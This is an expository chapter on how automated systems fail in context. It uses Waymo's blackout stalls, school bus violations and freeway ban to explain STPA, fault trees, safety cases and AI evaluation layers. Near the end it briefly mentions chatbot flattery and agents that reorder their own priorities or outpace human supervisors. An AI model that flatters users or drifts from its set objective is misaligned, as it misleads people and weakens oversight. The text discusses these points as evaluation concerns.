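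### Operating conditions, fallback stops and remote assistance

A car with level 4 driving automation does all the driving without human supervision, but only in certain places and conditions (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*). Engineers call these limits the car's operational design domain, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes a description of each company's. The domain is where the designers' claims about the world (Zave and Jackson's K) have to be true.

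A company can narrow the domain when one of those claims turns out to be false. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. St. Clair (2026) reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that the following November Waymo agreed to stop driving in San Francisco before a storm. Power cuts usually come without a forecast, so the cars are already on the road when one starts.

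A level 4 car also needs something safe to do when it cannot continue. The industry standard that defines the levels calls this fallback a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car waiting for help pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

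According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a Waymo car sends a request to a remote operations team when its software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed. An assistant sends back advice but does not steer the car, which then typically drives on. Assistants see live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to The Verge. In November 2025, Waymo announced that the program had passed an audit by TÜV Süd, a German inspection company, which compared it with industry best practices. A month later, the program could not keep up with the number of requests from cars.

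### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at a substation run by the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), caused the blackout. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car would sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But requests for confirmation spiked, assistants fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were.

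Most of the times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The messages to and from Mayor Daniel Lurie come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

- **Early afternoon:** The cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo began returning some cars to their depot because its own buildings had lost power.
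- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number, and answers slowed down.
- **5:46 pm:** Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended the service and began parking or recalling its cars.
- **8:24 pm:** Mawakana told Lurie that all the locations he had reported were clear.

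City staff had trouble reaching Waymo in the meantime. An official told the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 that dispatchers had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that a state law would require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds starting in July 2026.

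At a meeting with the commission on January 9, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, it disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help.

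KQED and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That appears to confuse stops with cars, since 829 cars made 1,593 stops, or nearly two each. The stop count also overstates the trouble at dark signals, because it includes some delays from ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to move the rest, and Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two.

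A few of these stops caused most of the known harm. SFCTA's summary of the hearing lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The confirmation rule relied on the assumption that requests would arrive a few at a time, so that an assistant would usually be free. That assumption was reasonable for a small fleet and a single broken traffic light. By December 2025 Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, and the blackout put many of them in front of dark signals at once. Similarly, Ariane 5's two navigation units failed together because they ran the same software under the same conditions.

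Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits the filing, in which each car followed its instructions. But somebody also chose what a car would do while it waited, so Waymo's fleet management was not the only thing at fault.

Experts disagreed about whether Waymo should have foreseen this. Rodney Brooks, the founder of iRobot, called it an edge case, an uncommon situation that designers had not considered. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios, "This is not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo's own remark about smaller outages supports Cummings, because it shows the company already knew that its cars would encounter dark signals and that some would send confirmation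 requests. Waymo could therefore have estimated how many requests its whole fleet might send in a larger outage.

### Whether the cars lost their connection

Several experts first suspected that the cars could not reach their assistants because the blackout had knocked out mobile networks. A Waymo spokesperson seemed to partly confirm this in an email, attributing some delays to the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity" (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). After the March hearing, CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported as fact that 5G service had failed and the cars had lost communication with their base.

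Waymo later blamed the number of requests in its December 23 post and its January filing, neither of which mentions lost connections. It gave the same explanation at the hearing.

A complete loss of contact is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of a surge, because the company can count only the requests that reach it. Many cars must still have been connected. A slower connection could still have made things worse, because assistants need video from the car and would have taken longer to answer each request if the video arrived late. The two explanations can both be partly right. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its connection records for that evening. It also has not explained why requests surged around 5 pm, two hours after the outage had peaked.

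### How the backlog grows

At the March hearing, Waymo put the number of its remote assistants at about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They served about 3,000 cars across the country. KQED took the figure to mean all the assistants Waymo employed, while CBS News took it to mean those on duty at any time. The example below uses CBS's reading, which is more favorable to Waymo. The other numbers in the example are invented.

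Suppose each request takes an assistant two minutes. The most the team can handle is:

**70 assistants ÷ 2 minutes per request = 35 requests per minute**

On an ordinary day the whole fleet sends 20 requests a minute, and the assistants can handle 35. A blackout adds another 20 a minute from cars at dark traffic signals, bringing the total to 40. The backlog then grows by 5 cars a minute, so 50 cars are waiting after 10 minutes and 100 after 20.

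Waiting cars also cause new requests, because a car stopped at an intersection may block another robotaxi. If one more car gets stuck each minute for every 50 waiting, the backlog grows each minute by 5 cars plus 2% of its current size.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting, if they block nobody | Wait for a new request | Cars waiting, if they block others | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
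| 10 | 50 | 1.4 minutes | 55 | 1.6 minutes |
| 20 | 100 | 2.9 minutes | 121 | 3.5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 4.3 minutes | 203 | 5.8 minutes |
| 40 | 200 | 5.7 minutes | 302 | 8.6 minutes |

The blocked cars make little difference at first, but after 40 minutes they have increased the backlog by half. If the requests from dark signals stop at that point, the team needs about 26 minutes to clear the backlog, compared with about 13 minutes without the blocked cars. In reality the backlog would grow more slowly as fewer cars remained free to get stuck. On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

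Pictures from the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others, so Smith noted that clearing a street might require freeing particular cars first. Based on observations of the wider industry, Smith also speculated that Waymo might lack a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could lengthen delays further. Brooks pointed out that human drivers will go around one stalled car but find a cluster of them dangerous.

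In the example, small changes would have prevented the backlog. Ten more assistants, or answers that took 15 seconds less, would have raised capacity to 40 requests a minute. Reducing requests about dark signals by a quarter would have cut the total to 35. Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

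### The school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo replied that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible. On that account, the car had the same difficulty as the photocopier Suchman studied, which could respond only to what it detected.

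NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

Waymo's recall document, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, attributes the violations to design features rather than visibility. The designers had included these features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it might be obstructing the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The rule makes sense for a city bus leaving a stop, but it assumes that the bus needs to move, which is false when a school bus is letting children cross.

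Waymo finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, and filed the recall on December 10, but the violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

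A test of the car's software alone might have recorded a success, because the car stopped, sent a sensible question and acted on the answer. But meeting the requirement that cars wait while children may be crossing also depended on an assistant in another state recognizing the signals. Land Line does not report why the assistant missed them.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, the Austin school district had counted 23 violations and the Atlanta district nine. Both districts asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were traveling to and from school. Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and that he was confident they handled these encounters better than human drivers.

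Human drivers also break this law often. One survey-based estimate is 42 million violations a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12. But comparing human drivers fairly with Waymo's robotaxis requires the number of violations per encounter for both, and neither Waymo nor the districts supplied it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency will look for the causes of the later incidents. Reports may have increased partly because districts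 had begun checking their cameras for Waymo cars. Even so, the January incident shows that correcting the software could not prevent every violation, because a wrong answer from an assistant could also lead to one.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 in California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on November 11 the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

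The company had already tried to correct this problem by recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June, after similar incidents in April and May. At the end of November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Waymo had solved the hand-signal problem before it filed the recalls. Its interim remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways. This shrinks the operating domain, so the assumptions that failed on freeways no longer have to be true there.

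### The crash record

Waymo's strongest defense is its crash record. In September 2026 the company said its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). In March it had told the supervisors that the figure for San Francisco was 88%.

An independent study published in 2026 also found a large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It first had to make the two sets of records comparable, because self-driving companies must report many minor bumps, while human drivers never report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers collected 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and estimated which of them a human driver would probably have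 reported. Only 22% qualified. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles:

**64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles**

The figure for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but its cars had driven too few miles there for a reliable comparison.

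In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs lists several limits of the comparison. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the study does not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to be less severe. A higher share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, though its cars have sensors that do not need light. The data end in 2024, so they do not cover the blackout or Waymo's later freeway trips.

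Raw crash counts are easier to misread. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo had reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, and another 186 by early October 2026. Waymo had more cars on the road, so the increase does not mean that each car became more dangerous. Over 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and the Waymo car was stationary in 82 of them. Other drivers probably caused many of those 82, although the counts cannot show whether the car had stopped somewhere unexpected.

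None of these limitations seems large enough to account for a 68% difference, so Waymo's cars were very probably safer than the average human driver on the streets where the IIHS compared them.

### Why a safe fleet can still burden a city

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes adds no crashes and no miles during that time, so the rate reflects neither the delay nor any harm to the patient. A designer who wanted only to reduce crashes would have good reason to make a car stop whenever its software was unsure, even though this would delay the people behind it. The crash rate is a better proxy for safety than thumbs-up ratings are for good advice, but it leaves out some of the ways cars can hurt people.

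An average also doesn't show when failures happen. Suppose each of the 829 cars gets stuck for a few minutes once every 60 days, at random. About 14 cars a day stall in different parts of the city, and hardly anyone notices. If all 829 stall on the same evening instead, the 60-day average is the same, but traffic stops and fire trucks can't get through. Human drivers make more mistakes than Waymo's cars, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

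Myrna Melgar, who chaired the March hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. City officials complained that firefighters were becoming roadside assistance for a private company, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the city relied too much on first responders to move stalled cars. Smith objects to this work as a public subsidy for developing the technology.

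The blackout was one of several examples. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services alongside the lower risk of serious crashes. The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

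### More human confirmation or less

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars should depend less on people. He argued that the traffic jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to act without confirmation. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and blamed regulators for requiring a 5G connection. He thinks people do not yet trust robots in an emergency, even where the robots drive better than people do.

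Cummings told Reuters, in an article carried by the Cyprus Mail, that remote staff exist to help when the automation does not respond as it should. She wants this support to be stronger, so she thinks the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both favor more permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Koopman also wants companies to prove that they can handle an earthquake, and suggests that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials.

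The blackout gives some support to Riggs, since the cars crossed thousands of dark signals. But Waymo has not said how many of those crossings followed a confirmation, so they do not show how well the cars would have done alone. The school bus incident in Austin also counts against relying on confirmation, because the car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was. An assistant who first sees a scene when the question arrives has much the same handicap as Bainbridge's plant operator, who has to take over without knowing what the process has been doing. However, Waymo's recall document describes cars that passed school buses because of their own software, so removing the assistants would not have solved that problem.

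A car can also safely wait for a clear answer behind a school bus, where the law requires it to stop, but a car waiting in an intersection may be blocking a fire truck. Waymo could therefore reasonably reduce routine questions at dark signals, as it has done, while requiring more certainty before a car passes a school bus. Fewer routine questions would also leave assistants more time for unusual ones, which is part of what Cummings wants. For the remaining questions, designers still have to decide what a car does when the answer is late, missing or wrong, and a hazard analysis of the confirmation process can examine each possibility.

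### Mindell's forecast

In October 2015 David Mindell, the historian whose account of human intentions in machines opened this subject, predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind (Dizikes, 2015, *Should cars be fully driverless?*). He argued that engineers had promised full automation for spacecraft, submersibles and airliners, yet the most advanced ones still had a driver or pilot somewhere in the network. Google's cars would have to identify every nearby object, keep perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches. He also expected people to dislike handing over something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation".

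Mindell underestimated how much of the driving people would let a machine do. By 2026 Waymo, which grew out of the Google project he criticized, had completed tens of millions of trips and was operating in 11 US cities without having met the conditions he listed. Faults in its software led to several recalls, but a robotaxi only has to make fewer dangerous mistakes than the drivers it replaces, who make many. Waymo still draws complaints about opacity, as when it called its number of stalled cars a trade secret, but the opacity has not kept passengers away.

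His point about people in the network has held up better. Waymo still needs remote assistants, roadside crews and, too often, firefighters. But their role is much smaller than the one he had in mind. With 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars, each covers about 43, and none of them steers, whereas the Apollo commanders he held up as a model landed with a hand on the joystick.

Mindell also called Google's approach "more brittle" than automation designed around people. The blackout and the closed freeway lanes support this, since cars that drove well in ordinary traffic failed when conditions changed. But he was comparing driverless cars with cars that assist a human driver, while the IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers in general. Nobody can tell from its figures whether an attentive driver with good automatic assistance would have fewer crashes than a Waymo car, so that part of his forecast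 remains untested.

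## Methods for evaluating an automated system in context

Waymo says its robotaxis stalled during the San Francisco blackout even though no part of the system broke. Engineers have two long-established methods for looking for hazards in a design, and both start from parts that break.

### What fault trees can miss

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of components. Analysts write down how each one can fail and what would happen next. A fault tree, like the one AECL drew for the Therac-25, runs the other way, from an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Analysts can then combine the failure rates. Suppose a robotaxi gets stranded if its radio fails, which happens on one trip in 10,000, or if its computer fails, which happens on one trip in 50,000. The chance of being stranded is about:

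**1/10,000 + 1/50,000 = 1.2 in 10,000 trips**

A fault tree can help a company decide whether to fit a car with a second radio. But a queue of unanswered questions can strand the car even when its radio and computer both work, and the tree includes the queue only if an analyst thinks of it.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that studying a system part by part works only if each part behaves in the system as it does alone and the parts don't affect one another through feedback loops. Failure rates also assume that failures are random, whereas a software error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) had already argued that methods built on failures deal poorly with software errors, complex human decisions and accidents that arise from interactions.

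The handbook describes several such accidents. In one, a car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices responded to the boats' movement as designed, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software shut down the descent engines 40 meters above the surface. The software was supposed to do this when sensors in the legs detected the ground, but unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal. Engineers expected this signal but left it out of the software requirements. The programmers had started the landing check early to spread the processor's work more evenly, so the software registered the false signal. Thomas (2024) presents this as a control loop in which misleading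 feedback gave the computer an incorrect model of the situation, which led to a dangerous command.

Fault trees and FMEA still work well for parts that break at known rates. A skilled analyst can add a software error to a fault tree, but the method gives little help in finding such errors.

### STPA on a robotaxi

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from how a system is controlled instead of how it fails. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then for reasons a controller might give them. A controller can be a person, a program or an organization.

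The example below describes a simplified robotaxi company. Its cars stop at school buses and dark traffic signals, ask a remote assistant whether to proceed, and wait for the answer. The design and the time limits are invented.

The analysts first list the losses that the people affected want to avoid:

- **L-1:** Someone dies or suffers an injury.
- **L-2:** Emergency services arrive too late.
- **L-3:** Passengers cannot finish their trips.

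They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

- **H-1:** A robotaxi moves into the path of a person or vehicle (L-1).
- **H-2:** A robotaxi stands where it blocks traffic (L-1, L-2, L-3).

"The assistant makes a mistake" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Analysts who began with it could easily overlook other causes. Reversing each hazard gives a rule for the whole system, such as "a robotaxi must not block traffic". The company also needs a rule for when prevention fails, such as "the company must find and move any car that blocks traffic".

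Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who can command whom and what feedback each controller receives. The handbook calls a controller's picture of the situation its process model.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet managers | Set staffing, send cars to an area, suspend service | Average waiting times, phone calls from the city | Whether there are enough assistants |
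| Remote assistant | "Proceed" or "wait" | The car's question, its video and a map | Whether the way is clear |
| Car's software | Steer, brake, accelerate | Cameras and other sensors, the assistant's answer | What is nearby and whether the car may go |

The table shows two gaps. An assistant sees one car's surroundings and may not know that this car is holding up five others. The managers see average waiting times but learn about a blocked ambulance only if somebody gets through by phone.

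In the third step, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the assistant's "proceed", they might write:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The assistant sends no answer while the car is standing in an intersection and the way is clear | H-2 |
| The controller gives it | The assistant sends "proceed" while a school bus has its stop arm out | H-1 |
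| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant sends "proceed" after a gap in the traffic has closed | H-1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The permission remains in force after a pedestrian steps into the road | H-1 |

Each entry has to describe the real situation, such as an extended stop arm, rather than the assistant's interpretation of it. Mistaken interpretations come in the next step, as possible causes. Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete, but a list of examples may not be, because someone still has to think of cases such as the school bus.

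The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could occur or how a safe command could fail to have its effect. Analysts consider broken equipment, flawed decision rules, bad commands from another controller, and missing or misleading feedback. Some scenarios for the robotaxi are:

- A power cut puts hundreds of cars at dark signals together. The managers see only the day's average waiting time, so they do not notice the queue, and a car waits in an intersection.
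- The video of a school bus does not show the stop arm clearly, so the assistant tells the car that no signals are active, and the software treats the answer as permission to pass.
- The video arrives five seconds late. A vehicle traveling at 30 miles per hour covers 220 feet in that time, so a road that looks clear to the assistant may no longer be.
- The assistant correctly sends "proceed", but another robotaxi is blocking the way. The system marks the question as answered, so nobody looks at the car again.

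Beginners often get stuck building the scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for them, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

The analysts turn the results into constraints that somebody can test:

| Constraint | Test |
|---|---|
| A car in an intersection must get an answer or clear the intersection within 60 seconds, even if a third of the fleet sends questions together | Simulate a citywide outage with the planned number of cars and a normal shift of real assistants |
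| A car must not pass a school bus while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers | Stage the scene on a closed road and have the assistant give the wrong answer |
| Permission must expire three seconds after the camera recorded the last picture the assistant saw | Delay the video by up to ten seconds and try to make the car move |
| Staff must get an alert if a car has permission but does not move within 30 seconds | Block a car's path after the assistant answers, and time the alert |

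The constraints can conflict. A 60-second limit pressures assistants to answer quickly, which may lead to more wrong answers about school buses. The analysts therefore have to repeat the analysis after changing the design. STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely each scenario is. The company can rank the scenarios by the losses they lead to, but it needs other information to judge which ones will happen often.

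### How well STPA has performed

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that the older methods found, and many others, at much lower cost. Their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a joint study by experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, NASA and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. Before learning what had gone wrong with those systems in service, they found flaws in design, requirements and human interactions that independent teams using the standard methods had overlooked.

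Hiding the outcomes was a good precaution, but the report gives no count of the hidden problems each method found or missed. Most of its conclusions are survey answers from about 20 FAA experts and some from the other agencies. All participants thought STPA was better at identifying assumptions about automation and human factors. Most also believed it would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew how the aircraft had crashed. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this was not an independent trial.

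An earlier case in the same report is stronger evidence. In 2014, Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an airliner's engine control system that had already passed its safety reviews and undergone two years of flight tests. The analysts found a single cause that could lead to a catastrophe, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behavior, and the company had to change the design. The FAA later approved similar systems on other aircraft, whose manufacturers had not used STPA. Twice, one of these systems unexpectedly shut down both of an aircraft's engines. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, both events happened as the 2014 analysis had predicted, and the eventual corrections matched its recommendations. The systems were not identical, and the account relies heavily on a workshop talk by Thomas, but the prediction came years before the events.

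The report's appendix lists other comparisons. Researchers at MIT and the University of Alabama found hazards in a military helicopter that the standard assessment had missed or wrongly rated as minor. Embraer found additional accident scenarios in an aircraft's smoke control system, including some that depended on hidden assumptions about people. Most of these examples come from talks at MIT's own STPA workshops, where people who tried the method and gave up are less likely to speak.

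In a less one-sided comparison, published in 2019, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system. They found that both methods revealed almost all the same types of hazard, though STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. STPA seems to be a valuable addition to the older methods, particularly for software and people, but not a replacement for them. How much it adds also depends on who uses it, since Thomas and Van Houdt say a team typically needs a facilitator with experience of real STPA projects.

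### Watching for an assumption to fail

An STPA report describes a design and its surroundings at one point in time. In 2015 Leveson proposed a way to keep checking the assumptions behind it, adapting a planning method from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Each of Leveson's leading indicators shows that a particular assumption is weakening or has failed, whereas many companies track general warning signs, such as the number of minor incidents. The company records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it proves false. It also plans actions to keep the assumption true.

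The following entry for the robotaxi company uses the invented figures from the Waymo example. In that example, 70 assistants could answer 35 questions a minute, and a fleet of 3,000 cars sent 20 questions a minute on an ordinary day and 40 during a blackout.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | In a citywide blackout, the cars will send no more than 35 questions a minute |
| Why it matters | If it is false, cars will wait in intersections and may block emergency vehicles (H-2) |
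| Action to keep it true | Managers hire assistants before they add cars |
| Signs that it is failing | The forecast for a blackout exceeds 30 questions a minute, or cars actually send more than 28 a minute for two minutes |
| Checks | Staff update the forecast before every expansion and hold a blackout drill twice a year, and software counts the questions continuously |
| Planned response | If the forecast is too high, managers postpone the expansion. If the actual number is too high, they call in standby assistants, stop sending cars to the area and have cars already there pull over |
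| Person responsible | The head of remote operations |

The forecast is the more useful of the two signs. The actual number stays at 20 until the lights go out, so it gives almost no warning. If questions increase in proportion to the fleet, the assumption becomes false when the fleet exceeds:

**35 ÷ 40 × 3,000 = 2,625 cars**

The forecast would reach its warning level of 30 at 2,250 cars, which leaves room to hire staff or redesign the confirmation process.

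Airlines and regulators have adopted parts of this idea. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a 2016 project by MIT and the airline Alitalia, which used STPA to record developers' hidden assumptions about how airlines would operate an aircraft and to derive leading indicators from them. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) acknowledges that designers of automation rely on assumptions about aircraft, pilots and operating conditions, and have trouble anticipating how much these will vary in service. The FAA wants designers and operators to monitor for conditions that nobody foresaw. Such monitoring is harder than applying Leveson's method, because an indicator can warn only about an assumption that somebody has written down.

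### Safety cases

A company also has to persuade other people that its tests and checks are sufficient. One way is to write a safety case, which consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what people have observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

Suppose the robotaxi company claims that a car waiting for an answer will not hold up an ambulance for more than a minute. Its evidence is a drill in which 300 cars all received answers within 40 seconds. The argument is that a real blackout will affect no more than 300 cars. If the company doubles its fleet, the record of the drill will still be accurate but will no longer support the claim.

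UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for safety cases for driverless cars and other autonomous products. The safety organization UL first published it in 2020, and the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman led the drafting. Developers have to build their own case, rather than pass a single road test prescribed for every car. The standard gives them long lists of subjects to consider, including maintenance, other road users and foreseeable misuse, and calls for an independent assessment. After deployment, developers track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case has stopped being true. These serve much the same purpose as Leveson's indicators.

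The value of a safety case depends on how hard people try to find fault with it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but in 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people responsible had treated the case as paperwork because they already assumed the aircraft was safe. The independent assessment in UL 4600 addresses this danger, provided that the assessor has time and reason to look for problems.

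### Layers of evaluation for AI

Developers have traditionally evaluated AI models with fixed sets of questions, which test a model apart from its users. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating generative AI in three layers. The capability layer covers what a model produces, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, society and the environment. They found that most existing safety evaluations covered only the capability layer.

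Flattery by chatbots shows why the layers need different methods. At the capability layer, developers can test how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The experiments by Cheng's group belonged to the human interaction layer, because they measured how willing people were to apologize after reading a flattering reply. To learn whether flattery affects friendships across a country, researchers would have to follow many people over a long time. Evidence is harder to get at each successive layer, and more influences besides the chatbot could explain a change.

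In 2025 Weidinger and colleagues called for a science of AI evaluation modeled partly on safety work in fields such as aviation and medicine. They wanted measures that reflect performance in real use, regular revision of those measures, and institutions to maintain them. They proposed a direction for the field but did not develop the missing tests.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

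AI agents make evaluation harder still, because they pursue a goal over many steps, choose which tools to use and may pass work to other agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods suit agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. It extracts 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions that the practices rely on.

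| Assumption behind the tests | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behavior into classes and try a sample from each | An agent works out new sequences of actions as it goes |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms are known before deployment | The set can grow afterwards |
| Repeated trials are independent samples from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences build up |
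| Results remain valid until somebody declares a change | An agent's memory can change its behavior without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent may reorder its priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents send one another free-form text that nobody specified in advance |
| A human supervisor can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents can be opaque and fast, and one person may have to watch many |

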